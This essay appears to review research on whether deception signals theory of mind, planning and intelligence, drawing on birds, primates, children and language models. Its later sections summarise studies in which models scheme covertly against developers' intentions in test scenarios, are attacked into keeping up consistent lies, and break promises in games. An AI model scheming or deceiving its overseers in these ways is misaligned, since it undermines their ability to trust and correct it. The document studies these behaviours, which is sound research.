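Scrub jays bury food and steal from one another's stores. Emery and Clayton (2001) let jays bury wax worms in a tray of sand, either while another jay watched or with the other bird's view blocked. Three hours later, each jay got its tray back in private, along with a fresh one, and could eat the worms or hide them again. Seven of the jays had previously stolen food that they had watched other jays hide. These seven re-hid 44% of the worms they dug up, mostly in new places, if a rival had watched them bury the worms, compared with 6% if they had buried them in private. When Emery and Clayton later repeated the experiment with the same birds, the figures were 28% and 8%.

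Emery and Clayton tested whether jays remember which tray a rival could see or just stay nervous for a few hours after being watched. The jays filled one tray in front of a rival and another in private, one straight after the other, and then got both trays back together. They re-hid 45% of the worms they recovered from the watched tray and 4% of those from the private one, so they must have remembered which tray the rival had been able to see.

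How much the jays re-hid also depended on their past experience. Those that had watched others hide food but had never stolen any re-hid very little, while those that had stolen food without first watching another bird hide it behaved like the original group. Emery and Clayton suggest that a jay uses its own experience as a thief to foresee that another bird may steal from it.

A jay that moves its food in private leaves its rival with a false belief about where the food is, just as the mother does with the boy. But the jay may not be thinking about this belief. It could be following the rule "if another bird was in view when I used this tray, move the food". The effect of having been a thief is harder to explain with this rule, though perhaps a jay has to learn that food gets stolen before it starts to follow it.

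For a better test, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, took the rival out of sight. Ravens finish hiding food faster when other ravens can watch, and go back less often to improve the hiding place. The experiment used two rooms separated by a wall with two windows, and each window had a cover with a peephole. Each raven first learned to look through a peephole to find out where a person was hiding food next door. It then got its own food to hide while the windows were covered, one peephole was open, and a loudspeaker played raven calls in the empty room.

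When the peephole was open, the nine ravens hid their food faster and went back to it less often than when it was closed, much as they did when real ravens could watch through an open window. None of them had ever seen another raven at a peephole. Bugnyar and colleagues conclude that the ravens worked out from their own experience that a raven next door might be able to see them.

Kuznar, Pavlic and colleagues (2020), in *Deconstructing the Raven's Theory of Mind*, reply that a raven could do all this just by knowing that there is another raven in the next room and that there is an open path between some spot in that room and here. It can learn the first fact by hearing the other raven instead of seeing it, just as a gazelle runs from a tiger that it can only hear. The second fact is geometry, and any animal that understands seeing must keep track of open paths as well, so adding an understanding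 of seeing doesn't change how the raven is predicted to behave. Kuznar and colleagues make the same objection to the jay experiment and to similar work on chimpanzees, and they doubt that any experiment using current methods could avoid it.

If they are right, the peephole result has a likelihood ratio of 1, because mind-readers and behaviour-readers would produce it equally often. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, had already objected that explanations of this kind look ad hoc, since there is rarely any evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn the rule. The objection is strong against a rule about peepholes, as no thief had ever used one to rob these ravens, but weaker against a rule about open paths, which a raven could have learned anywhere. However, a raven that applies such a rule to a hole it has only looked through from the other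 side has something quite close to a concept of seeing, and part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as such a concept.

Even on the generous reading, the ravens were responding to what a rival could see, not to what it believed. Bugnyar and colleagues say so, and they grant that there is little evidence that animals attribute false beliefs to others. Their ravens could also hide food on the side of the room out of view of the open peephole. On average they made 2.78 caches there and 1.78 in view of the hole, which is not a significant difference with nine birds.

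### Chimpanzees and misinformed rivals

Of these animal experiments, the closest to a false-belief test used pairs of chimpanzees competing for fruit. An earlier study, *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare and colleagues, 2000), had found that a low-ranking chimpanzee prefers food that her dominant rival cannot see, even when a head start forces her to choose before the rival has moved.

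Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, then varied what the dominant animal had seen earlier. The experimenters always put the fruit behind one of two barriers, on the low-ranking animal's side. Sometimes the dominant did not see them do it. Sometimes she did, but they then closed her door and moved the fruit behind the other barrier, which left her misinformed. In the control trials she saw everything. The low-ranking chimpanzees watched all of this, and they got more of the fruit when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than when she knew where it was.

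But the amount of fruit the low-ranking animals got also depended on what the dominant did. If the dominant ran to the wrong barrier, her rival could get the fruit without understanding anything about her beliefs. How often the low-ranking animal held back is a better measure, because she had to set out before the dominant came in. She held back less when the dominant had seen nothing than when the dominant knew where the fruit was. Six of seven animals also held back less when the dominant was misinformed, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.109). So there is better evidence that chimpanzees keep track of a rival's ignorance than of her false beliefs. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) also cite a non-verbal false-belief test that five-year-olds passed easily and chimpanzees failed.

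Chimpanzees hide from competitors without much training. In an older experiment by Woodruff and Premack, a human in a mask kept any food that a chimpanzee pointed out to him. Only two of the four chimpanzees learned to stop helping him, and they needed dozens of trials. *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2006) used a more natural contest, in which a human pulled food out of reach when a chimpanzee came for it. From the first trials, eight chimpanzees tended to approach by a route he could not see, sometimes walking away from the food first to do so. Such quick success is hard to explain by trial and error within the experiment. But hiding only keeps the competitor ignorant, which is simpler than giving him a particular false belief.

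### Deceivers that may only read behaviour

The dodging mice near Warsaw are a good case for the behaviour-reading account. d'Isa and colleagues looked for dodges in which the hidden mouse took advantage of its pursuer's distraction. They counted the pursuer as distracted if it had its back turned, was looking elsewhere, was running too fast to turn round, or was eating or grooming. A pursuer that is running too fast to turn may still know where the other mouse is. In all these situations the pursuer will be slow to react, and a mouse can judge this from movement and posture.

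Female macaques and lower-ranking males often mate where the alpha male is unlikely to interfere. They could learn by trial and error to keep away from him, whereas hiding behind something with him on the other side might involve some grasp of what he can see. To separate these two explanations, Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015) put screens in the enclosures of four groups for *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*. One type of screen had peepholes through which a couple could watch the others.

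The macaques hardly used the screens. Of 965 sexual interactions that did not involve the alpha male, only 14 took place near one, 6 of them on the hidden side and 8 on the side he could see. Yet rhesus macaques of both sexes were farther from him while mating than at other times. A macaque can make mating less conspicuous by keeping its distance, without thinking about what the alpha male sees or believes. Macaques may still be capable of such thoughts, since Overduin-de Vries and colleagues cite some evidence from other experiments that long-tailed macaques can work out what others see.

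### Children who lie

Researchers can ask a child what somebody else believes and compare her answers with how she lies. Early studies reached different conclusions about when children start to deceive. *Small-scale deceit* (1989), whose subtitle calls deception a "marker" of early theories of mind, reports on 50 children aged two and a half to five who played a hide-and-seek board game. Even the youngest used deceptive strategies, well before children passed Wimmer and Perner's test.

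The psychologist Beate Sodian found that children under about three and a half consistently failed to deceive a competitor, even when the conditions made it easy. She also found that three- and four-year-olds could keep the competitor from a prize more easily by physical means than by lying or pointing to the wrong place. Both kinds of task gave the children a reason to thwart the competitor, so their difficulty with deception was probably not due to a lack of competitive spirit. Sodian thinks the difficulty lay in creating a false belief in someone else. That may be right, although a child who lies also has to hold back the true answer.

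Later studies have mostly measured the correlation between lying and theory of mind. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 of them, covering 7,826 children aged 2 to 14, and found a correlation of 0.23, which means the two share about 5% of their variation. If scores on both followed a bell curve, a child in the top half for lying would have a 57% chance of being in the top half for theory of mind, instead of 50%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.35, far below the ratio of 9 for the good deception test in the earlier example.

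This weakness is partly due to noisy tests, since a young child's answers to one or two questions about a story are an imprecise measure of theory of mind. The strength of the link also depends on what the researchers counted as lying. Lee and Imuta found the strongest link with keeping up a lie and the weakest with lying spontaneously, so theory of mind is more closely related to children's capacity for deception than to their propensity for it. A child who has denied peeking at a hidden toy has to think about what the listener would conclude if she said what colour it is. Whether she lies in the first place depends more on how much she wants the prize and how wrong she thinks lying is.

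Many children also lie before they can pass the false-belief task. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, followed 97 Chinese children, who were just under four on average at the start. In each of ten rounds, a child hid a sticker under one of two cups and an adult asked where it was. The child could keep the sticker if the adult guessed wrong. At the first session, the children misled the adult in 4.55 rounds on average, but only 10% passed the false-belief task. Even if those 10% lied in every round, the others must have lied in nearly four of the ten rounds on average.

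These other children were not pointing at random. Scores varied almost as much as a scale from 0 to 10 allows, so most children misled the adult either nearly every time or hardly ever. But the adult always picked the cup the child pointed to, so a child could succeed with the rule "point to the other cup and keep the sticker". A child who did this would be on the same level as the limping dog.

A lie that changes with the listener is a better sign of mind-reading. In her dissertation, Mareike Klafka found that children at the age of four adapt their lies to what the listener knows, and that selective lying was present at three but not at two. Smith and colleagues suggested this kind of test for the whining dog, whose owner may or may not be sceptical.

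### Training children to understand minds and to lie

A correlation between lying and understanding minds could mean that understanding minds leads children to lie, that lying helps them understand minds, or that both improve with age and general ability. To try to separate these explanations, researchers in two experiments trained children in one skill and tested them for the other.

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Ding and colleagues chose three-year-olds who never lied in a hiding game, even though they lost the candy every time they told the adult where it was. The researchers then taught some of the children about mental states, such as knowing and thinking, and taught a control group about physical concepts. According to South Carolina Public Radio (2015), the children who had learned about mental states then lied in about 6 rounds out of 10,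 and the control group in fewer than 2. The effect lasted more than a month.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of the first premise. Repeatedly losing the candy had not taught these children to point to the other cup, but lessons about minds did, and lessons in physical concepts had much less effect. Any one lie was also at least three times as likely to come from a child taught about minds as from one who was not, a much higher likelihood ratio than the 1.35 above. But Ding and colleagues had picked children who did not lie at all beforehand, which removed most of the other reasons why one child lies more than another. Those reasons remain in an ordinary group of children, so a lie there is weaker evidence of theory of mind.

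The University of Toronto's *Learning to lie has cognitive benefits* describes the reverse experiment, which Ding and colleagues published in 2018. The 42 preschoolers in the study, about 40 months old on average, at first showed no ability to lie. Over four days, they played a game in which they hid a treat in one hand and kept it if an adult chose the other. The experimenters taught some of them to win by lying, but not the others. Afterwards, the children who had been taught to lie did better on tests of theory of mind and executive function (mental control skills such as suppressing a ready response).

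This experiment provides weaker evidence than the first because it involved only 42 children and tested them soon after the training. It is also unclear whether lying itself caused the benefit. The researchers attribute the benefit to goal pursuit, problem solving and tracking what others think. An honest game might exercise all of these, such as one in which a child gives directions to somebody who missed part of what happened.

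If each skill builds the other, children who are ahead in one should make faster progress in the other even without lessons. Zhao and colleagues tested this by seeing the same children three times, about four months apart. They asked whether a child's score in one skill predicted how the other skill would change by the next session, and controlled for age and verbal ability. The results were mixed:

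- Children who understood that other people can want different things lied more by the second session (a standardised effect of 0.23). But 91% of the children already understood this at the start, so the finding rests on about nine children who did not.
- Between the second and third sessions, knowing that others can lack information one has oneself predicted more lying (0.19, p = 0.056), and so did better control over impulses (p = 0.063). Neither result quite reached significance.
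- Understanding false beliefs did not predict any increase in lying.
- Children who lied more at the second session made *less* progress in understanding how a person with a mistaken belief will feel (−0.29).

The last result goes against the idea that lying builds theory of mind, at least in everyday life. An earlier longitudinal study, which began when the children were about four and a half, found no link between lying and either theory of mind or executive function. Zhao and colleagues suspect that nearly all of those children could already lie, so differences in understanding no longer mattered.

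If both training experiments are right, deception and theory of mind each help the other. Deception can still be a marker of theory of mind, since a marker only has to change the probability that a child has it. But a child may lie before she understands beliefs, so a lie may be an early sign of that understanding rather than proof that she already has it, as people often assume. In the 2018 experiment, the children lied because an adult had shown them how, and they did better on theory of mind tests afterwards.

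We also learn less about a child's understanding of the other player if somebody taught her the trick than if she worked it out herself, because the teaching explains the lie. Coaching a whole class to win the sticker game would make lying more common among children with little theory of mind, and so lower the likelihood ratio of a lie. Some of the coached children might come to understand minds better, but unless nearly all of them did, the game would be a worse test than before.

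### Language models and false beliefs

Hagendorff (2024) gave language models false-belief questions and situations in which they could deceive somebody. In one scenario that Keller and Eisenmann describe, a burglar asks where to find an expensive item. Larger models such as GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies, and newer models did much better than earlier ones on both kinds of task. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the study is now mostly of historical interest, but the debate about what such tasks measure continues.

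Shkolnikov objects that the prompts supplied the deceptive goal. The model was told that it wanted a certain outcome, which it could achieve only by deceiving. Success is therefore evidence that the models can deceive, not that they tend to. Hagendorff also tried prompts that omitted this explicit instruction but encouraged a Machiavellian attitude, and the models deceived more. Shkolnikov takes this as further evidence that the context shapes the behaviour.

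A test of theory of mind can supply the goal, because the question is what a model can do. The more serious part of Shkolnikov's objection here is that the prompts also stated what the other agent knew, so the model never had to infer a hidden mental state. Models also learn from a huge amount of text that includes stories about people tricking burglars, and a model that had learned how such stories usually end might give the right answer without representing the burglar's beliefs.

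The same worry applies to ordinary false-belief tests, which researchers have been publishing for decades. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks, but critics pointed out that it had probably seen these tasks in training. Kosinski (2024) used forty newly written tasks and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Keller and Eisenmann review the dispute.

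Ullman (2023) made small changes to the task that removed the false belief. In the original, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. In his version the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still answered that she would expect chocolate, as though the task had not changed. However, Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many such errors disappear when the prompt states that people can see through a transparent bag. These errors may therefore reflect a gap in knowledge about transparent bags rather than an inability to represent beliefs. The dispute about ravens involves a similar choice between explanations, but with a language model researchers can reword the prompt as often as they like.

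A harder test is to have the model create a belief in someone else instead of answering questions about one. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making one character believe that an object is in a certain room when it is somewhere else. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but could not talk to them. To create a false belief, it had to let a character see the object in one place and then move it while that character was out of the room. Some goals involved beliefs about other beliefs, and some tasks combined up to three goals. Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story with the same outcome and had to say where everything was and who believed what.

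Their counts for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs give these success rates:

| Model | Answering questions about the beliefs | Producing the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Three models answered more than 80% of the question sets correctly but created the required beliefs in fewer than half of the tasks. Changing what somebody believes evidently takes planning as well as knowing what they believe. GPT-5 did about equally well on the questions and the tasks, and was the only model to do better than the 40 people who took the test. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher.

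GPT-5 succeeded at the action version of a task 82% of the time when it passed the question version, and 73% of the time when it failed the question version. If both versions drew on the same understanding of the characters' beliefs, one would expect a larger difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 52% and 31%. The models' success also varied more than people's did when Slater and colleagues moved the same goals to a different setting, such as from a hotel to a military base. The researchers suggest that the models may rely more on associations between words and less on a single general ability.

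Both people and models were less successful at producing false beliefs than true ones, presumably because a false belief requires hiding something. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high for false beliefs as for true ones. The task again supplied the goals, and the characters went wherever the model sent them, so it tested capacity under easy conditions.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played 150 rounds as an employee who decides whether to work or shirk. Their opponent was a computer program that played the employer, decided whether to inspect, and adapted to the player. A clever employee considers how her choices affect the employer's expectations, and may work for a few rounds so that the inspections stop. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. In repeated games of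 rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted how far ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent, and outperformed people.

Scores depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points when asked only for its choice, but 27.8, about the human level, when it first had to predict what the employer would do. A test without that step would have badly underestimated its capacity. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved when asked to predict, from 14.2 to 22.4 points, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so perhaps the new prompt helped mainly by making Gemini switch more often. A higher score in a game of deception and suspicion therefore doesn't always mean better mind-reading.

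The most direct check is to change only what the listener knows. Shkolnikov experimented on two families of open-weight models (which anyone can download and examine), using guessing games and simulated share trading. Some behaviour that looked deceptive had no deceptive mechanism behind it. In other cases, changing the listener's information changed how strongly the model preferred a deceptive answer, which would not happen if the model simply had a fixed habit of saying false things. But the models might have learned from their training text how people treat informed and uninformed listeners, without representing what this listener believes, much as the ravens may have responded to an open path rather than to being seen.

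## Deception as a sign of planning and self-control

A liar who knows exactly what the listener believes can still blurt out the truth or tell a story that the next question exposes as false. The argument that deception indicates general capability because of the abilities it requires therefore also assumes that deceiving takes planning and self-control. Psychologists test this assumption mainly by measuring executive function, which includes working memory (holding things in mind), inhibition (suppressing a ready response) and switching between tasks.

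### The steps of a lie

*Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou et al., 2013) presents the Activation-Decision-Construction model, an account of how people answer a question with a lie. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz et al., 2023) explains which executive functions the model involves. Suppose an employee left work early yesterday to watch a football match, and his manager asks where he was.

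1. The question brings the match to mind, usually automatically, and the truth enters his working memory.
2. He decides whether to lie, which means keeping the truth in working memory while he considers the situation.
3. If he decides to lie, he has to hold back the true answer, which takes inhibition.
4. He makes up something plausible, such as a dentist's appointment. Most liars mix truth and falsehood, so he may say truthfully that he left at two and caught the bus. Moving between the true and false parts takes switching, and keeping track of them takes working memory.
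5. He remembers what he said, in case the manager asks about his teeth next week.

Walczyk and colleagues later extended the model to rehearsed lies. Someone who has prepared an answer only has to remember to lie, recall the answer and perhaps adjust it a little, which takes less effort than inventing one.

Experiments support several of these steps. Participants told Walczyk and colleagues that when they lied, the truth came to mind automatically and got in the way. They found it hardest to lie about well-practised truths, much as people struggle to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. Having to decide whether to lie and making up the lie both added to the effort.

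The decision to lie is the step closest to planning. Researchers have seldom studied it, because it is easier to tell participants when to lie than to let them choose, as *Telling Lies* points out. A planner would compare the likely results of lying with those of telling the truth. Masip, in *Testing Walczyk et al.'s ADCAT*, reports an experiment in which people's choices were related to the consequences they expected from telling the truth, but not to those they expected from lying. Perhaps they lied to escape an awkward situation without thinking much about what would happen afterward.

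### Self-control and skill at lying

If lying takes executive function, people with more of it might lie more often or more successfully. *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (Sai et al., 2021) combined 47 papers covering 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19. Lying correlated at 0.13 with executive function and 0.17 with theory of mind. A correlation of 0.13 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so a lie is very weak evidence about a child's self-control. But executive function was more closely related to keeping up a lie than to telling it.

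Experiments on adults provide stronger evidence that lying takes effort. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Aldert Vrij and others in which people who had taken part in a mock crime told a true or false story about it, either in the order of events or in reverse. Police officers who listened could tell the true stories from the false ones up to 87% of the time, whereas people usually manage about 54%. Telling a story backwards uses up working memory, which leaves a liar with less for keeping the story plausible, while someone telling the truth can recall what happened.

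Asking people to tell their story in reverse order does not always help detect lies. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* reports that it did not help with lies about people's plans, perhaps because even an honest person has no memory of a future event. Atkinson (2019), in *What makes a good liar?*, found that good liars did just as well in reverse order. Sporer (2016), in *Deception and Cognitive Load*, objects that such experiments raise cognitive load but do not investigate which mental processes it affects. Reverse order might mainly disrupt a liar's memory of the story and have little effect on inhibition.

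Even if lying always uses executive function, good liars don't necessarily have more of it than bad ones. Driving requires eyesight, but most licensed drivers see well enough, so an eye test would be a poor way to find the best driver. Similarly, most adults may have enough self-control for an ordinary lie.

Studies that compare individual liars fit this explanation fairly well. Atkinson found that working memory and task switching were related to lying well, but inhibition was not. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues tested 400 adults, who each argued for their real opinion on a topic and for the opposite one, once aloud and once in writing. Three people judged whether each statement was sincere. Only fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) predicted whose lies they believed, while none of the measures of executive function did.

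These null results are weaker evidence than they seem. The judges read transcripts of the spoken statements, so they couldn't hear hesitations that might have given away a struggling liar. Nobody asked follow-up questions either, so the study tested the kind of lie for which executive function matters least in children. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues cite another experiment in which people who were better at switching tasks lied faster, but lying faster doesn't necessarily make a lie more convincing.

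### One denial or a whole story

A boy who ate the last biscuit and says "no" when his mother asks about it has to hold back the true answer. He needs no plan, because the rule "deny everything" would produce the same reply. If she then asks where he was, who was with him and why there are crumbs on his bed, each answer has to fit the earlier ones and whatever she already knows. Holding back the truth may also get harder with time. Walczyk and colleagues describe four studies by Lane and Wegner in which trying not to think about a secret made it come to mind more easily.

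A deception that survives many questions is much better evidence of planning than a single denial. Suppose a liar with a well-planned story gives an answer that fits the rest 95% of the time, and a liar who invents each answer without regard to the others does so 70% of the time. One fitting answer favours the planner by a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4. If the answers are independent, ten fitting answers in a row favour the planner by a ratio of (0.95 / 0.70)¹⁰, or about 21.

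Asking the same question ten times would add little, because the liar could repeat the first answer. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* discusses experiments in which liars had similar advantages. They knew more interviews were coming, were asked only about the main points, and had their first interview straight after the event, which helped them remember what they had said.

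Unexpected questions are a harder test. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes an experiment in which pairs of people either had lunch together or pretended that they had, and then prepared for separate interviews. The interviewers asked questions the liars had not planned for, such as who had sat closest to the door. Observers could identify the liars at a rate better than chance from disagreements between their answers or between their drawings of the restaurant.

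A liar can also stay consistent by making each new answer fit the earlier ones, which takes memory and self-control but no foresight. The best evidence of planning is something the deceiver does before it is needed, as when an embezzler alters invoices before the auditor arrives. A well-prepared lie may need less self-control to tell, so a liar who shows no strain may have prepared thoroughly or may be good at improvising.

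### The chimpanzee that hid stones

Preparation of this kind would be especially striking in an animal. Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, used to throw stones at visitors. According to a 2009 report, he collected the stones from the moat hours before visitors came and piled them on the shore. Critics objected that nobody had recorded how he made the first piles, so the habit might have begun by accident.

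Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, followed the chimpanzee from the start of the 2010 season. Three times he approached the first group of visitors with an aggressive display, and each time their guide moved them back before he could throw. When the group returned about three hours later, he walked towards them calmly with two pieces of concrete in his hand, stopped to bite into an apple from the moat, and then threw.

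The next day, two more displays failed in the same way. After the group had left, Santino fetched hay from indoors, made a heap near the visitors' area and put projectiles under it. When the visitors came back an hour later, he was sitting beside the heap, and he threw a projectile without any display. The zookeepers had never seen a heap of hay there before.

Over the season, Osvath and Karvonen recovered 46 projectiles from the island, 35 of them under hay or behind logs and rock. Santino never displayed before his 8 throws with hidden projectiles, but he did before 7 of 8 throws or attempted throws with projectiles in plain view. He hid projectiles only when no visitors were in sight, after a group had left.

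The calm walk with the apple could have been spontaneous. The hay is better evidence of planning, because the effort of fetching it was useful only if the visitors returned. Still, he had carried hay outside to rest on and had piled up stones for years, so he only had to combine two habits. Osvath and Karvonen also accept that he could have done all this without any idea of what the visitors believed. He might have understood that people do not react to things outside their line of gaze, or have learned from experience how they behave.

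All of this comes from one animal, and the researchers directly saw him hide projectiles only four times. In 2011 he neither stored nor threw any. A hip injury slowed him down at first, but he showed no interest after it healed.

If Santino did plan, he probably did so without theory of mind. In that case, a planned deception is not evidence of every ability listed in the original argument. His planning also may not have extended far beyond throwing stones. Osvath and Karvonen mention an experiment in which chimpanzees failed to plan for a later exchange with a person.

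### Language models under questioning

A language model can usually refer back to everything it has said in a conversation because the text stays in its input. It therefore needs less memory than a person to keep a story consistent, but it still has to work out what its earlier statements imply.

In December 2024, Meinke and colleagues reported that leading models would scheme in test scenarios, covertly pursuing a goal their developers did not intend while appearing to comply. They also questioned models afterwards to see whether the deception would continue.

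Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, tested this with simpler lies. They instructed models to give false answers to trivia, translation and arithmetic questions and to stick to them. After each lie, they gave the model an unrelated task and then a follow-up question. Llama 3.3 lied in 98% of its first answers and OpenAI's o1 in 71%. But Llama lied again in fewer than 9% of the follow-ups, and at most 59% of those second lies were consistent with the first. o1 lied again in 91% of the follow-ups, and 75% of those lies were consistent. Multiplying these rates shows that o1 kept up a consistent lie through both questions in about 48% of cases and Llama in at most 5%, so a test of single lies would have ranked them in the wrong order.

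Llama may have been able to continue the deception but gone back to its usual honesty after the interruption. Both models are also old now. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) used a longer interrogation of 50 questions, many of which built on earlier answers. The subjects were 63 real people answering as themselves and models playing invented people. Keeping a false identity consistent takes many of the same skills as deception, though playing a character on request is not deception. One character named its spouse, later said that the spouse had died in 2004, and later still dated the marriage to 2018, a contradiction that appears only when all three statements are combined.

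Four groups of characters based on Gemini 3 Flash avoided contradicting themselves in 97% or 98% of their answers, compared with 94% for the real people. However, the characters gave substantive answers to only 38% to 71% of the questions, while the real people did so for 86%. A character that keeps evading questions is unlikely to contradict itself, so a test of sustained deception has to count evasions as well as contradictions.

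Evasive answers can also expose a liar. In Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues' *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned two models about an incident such as a hacked email account, knowing that one was allowed to lie. The liar gave shorter, vaguer and less helpful answers. A simple rule based on these signs identified it 75.6% of the time, while players did so only 56.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Much of the liar's success came from players overlooking these signs.

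A bluff can be enough to break a false story. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) gives the example of a model playing a guilty suspect, which confessed almost at once when the detective made up a GPS tracker. A careful liar would have asked whether the tracker existed. The model may have treated whatever the other player said as part of the story, which is reasonable in most role-play but makes a suspect easy to trick in an interrogation.

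Researchers can look for planning more directly by asking a model for its plan before it speaks. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models played economic games. Each model wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. In the games with the most broken promises, over 90% of them were already in the private plan. But in one game, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken promises were planned. The same model could also be honest in one game and break nearly every promise in another.

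A model can plan a false statement without having a good reason for it. In one game, the models shared a restaurant bill, which tempts each diner to order something expensive. Llama 4 Maverick regularly planned in private to order the cheap meal, announced that it would order the expensive one, and then ordered the cheap one. It is hard to see what it gained by misleading the others. The instructions also required a plan for only one move ahead, and Shi and colleagues warn that the written plan may not reflect what determined the model's choice.

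### With and without written reasoning

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them room to plan. If their ability to plan limits how well they deceive, writing out their reasoning should make them better at deception.

Reasoning often makes models less likely to deceive. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models dilemmas such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work when honesty would cost a pay rise. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and more often when they reasoned first. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to think. Another model read the reasoning with any statement of the decision removed. It recognised 97% of the cases that ended in honesty but did no better than chance on those that ended in deception.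 Rewording the question also reversed deceptive choices more easily than honest ones. The deceptive choices therefore look more like slips than the results of a plan, but the experiment measured how readily models deceive rather than how well they can do it.

Games measure skill better. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5-mini played an impostor who has to eliminate the other players without being found out. It won 58% of its matches at the original reasoning setting and 21% at a higher one. With more reasoning it became cautious, and three of its five wins came from running out the clock. The result comes from one model, with 24 matches at the higher setting. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which private deliberation increased strategic deception, so the effect may depend on the game.

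Lying more does not necessarily bring more success either. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), GPT-5's bids became more deceptive when it was given explicit permission to deceive, but it did not win more contracts.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, survey research on strategic behaviour more broadly and conclude that neither larger models nor standard reasoning methods reliably improve it. In one set of social tests, for example, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did about as well as one with 8 billion. Most of the evidence comes from models such as GPT-4 and o1-preview, so the conclusion may not hold for current ones. GPT-5 has since matched people in the game between employer and employee.

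The kind of reasoning seems to matter more than the amount. van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which longer reasoning lowered models' scores on theory-of-mind tests. In the experiments they describe, scores rose, with less text, when models had to propose several hypotheses about a character's thoughts and check them against the character's actions. GPT-4 also coordinated better with a partner when it had to predict the partner's move first. A low score at one reasoning setting is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot deceive. Measuring capacity requires trying several settings and prompts and using the best result.

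## Deception and general intelligence in animals and people

Theory of mind, planning and self-control each help with some kinds of deception, but none of them is general capability. A more direct test compares deception with intelligence across species or people. Primatologists began making this comparison early because many of them suspect that deception helped make primates intelligent.

### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

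*Machiavellian Monkeys* (Zimmer, 2004) reports that brain tissue uses 16 times as much energy as the same weight of muscle. Yet monkeys and apes have brains about twice as large as expected for mammals of their size, mainly because of a bigger neocortex, the outer layer that handles abstract associations. Large brains must therefore have brought some benefit. Some explanations are ecological, for example that a larger brain helps an animal remember where fruit ripens or get at hidden food.

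The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which primatologists developed in the 1980s, holds that the main benefit of intelligence was social. A monkey lives among rivals that it may also need as allies. It gains by outwitting them, seeing through their tricks, and keeping track of who has helped whom. As its companions get better at this, it needs more intelligence to keep up.

If the hypothesis is right, species that deceive more or have more complicated social lives should have larger brains. But this alone would not make deception a marker of general capability. Social competition might have produced an all-purpose intelligence, in which case the best deceivers should also be good at using tools and finding new foods. Or it might have produced a specialised social skill that is little use for anything else.

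### Neocortex size and deception

Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, compared brain measurements with field records of tactical deception in 18 species from all the major branches of the primates. After adjusting for how much observers had studied each species, they found that those with a larger neocortex deceived more often. The blog Isegoria quotes a New Scientist report that bush babies and lemurs, which have a relatively small neocortex, were among the least deceptive.

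The size of the rest of the brain had no significant effect, which suggests that the result is not just due to differences in body size. Group size had no significant effect either, which fits poorly with the hypothesis, since a larger group gives each animal more relationships to keep track of.

Byrne's own explanation, in the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), is that a deceiver has to learn quickly in social situations. It must take account of many individuals, their kinship, their past quarrels and "perhaps even what they know". On this account, a larger neocortex mainly helps an animal learn about its companions, and the animal might never think about their beliefs.

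The study's correlation cannot show that deception is more than a side effect of having a big brain, although Zimmer writes that the study showed this. The same pattern would appear if the neocortex had grown because it helped primates find fruit, and had made them better at deceiving as a by-product. The study also compared deception with the size of a brain region, not with any other ability.

### One factor in 62 species

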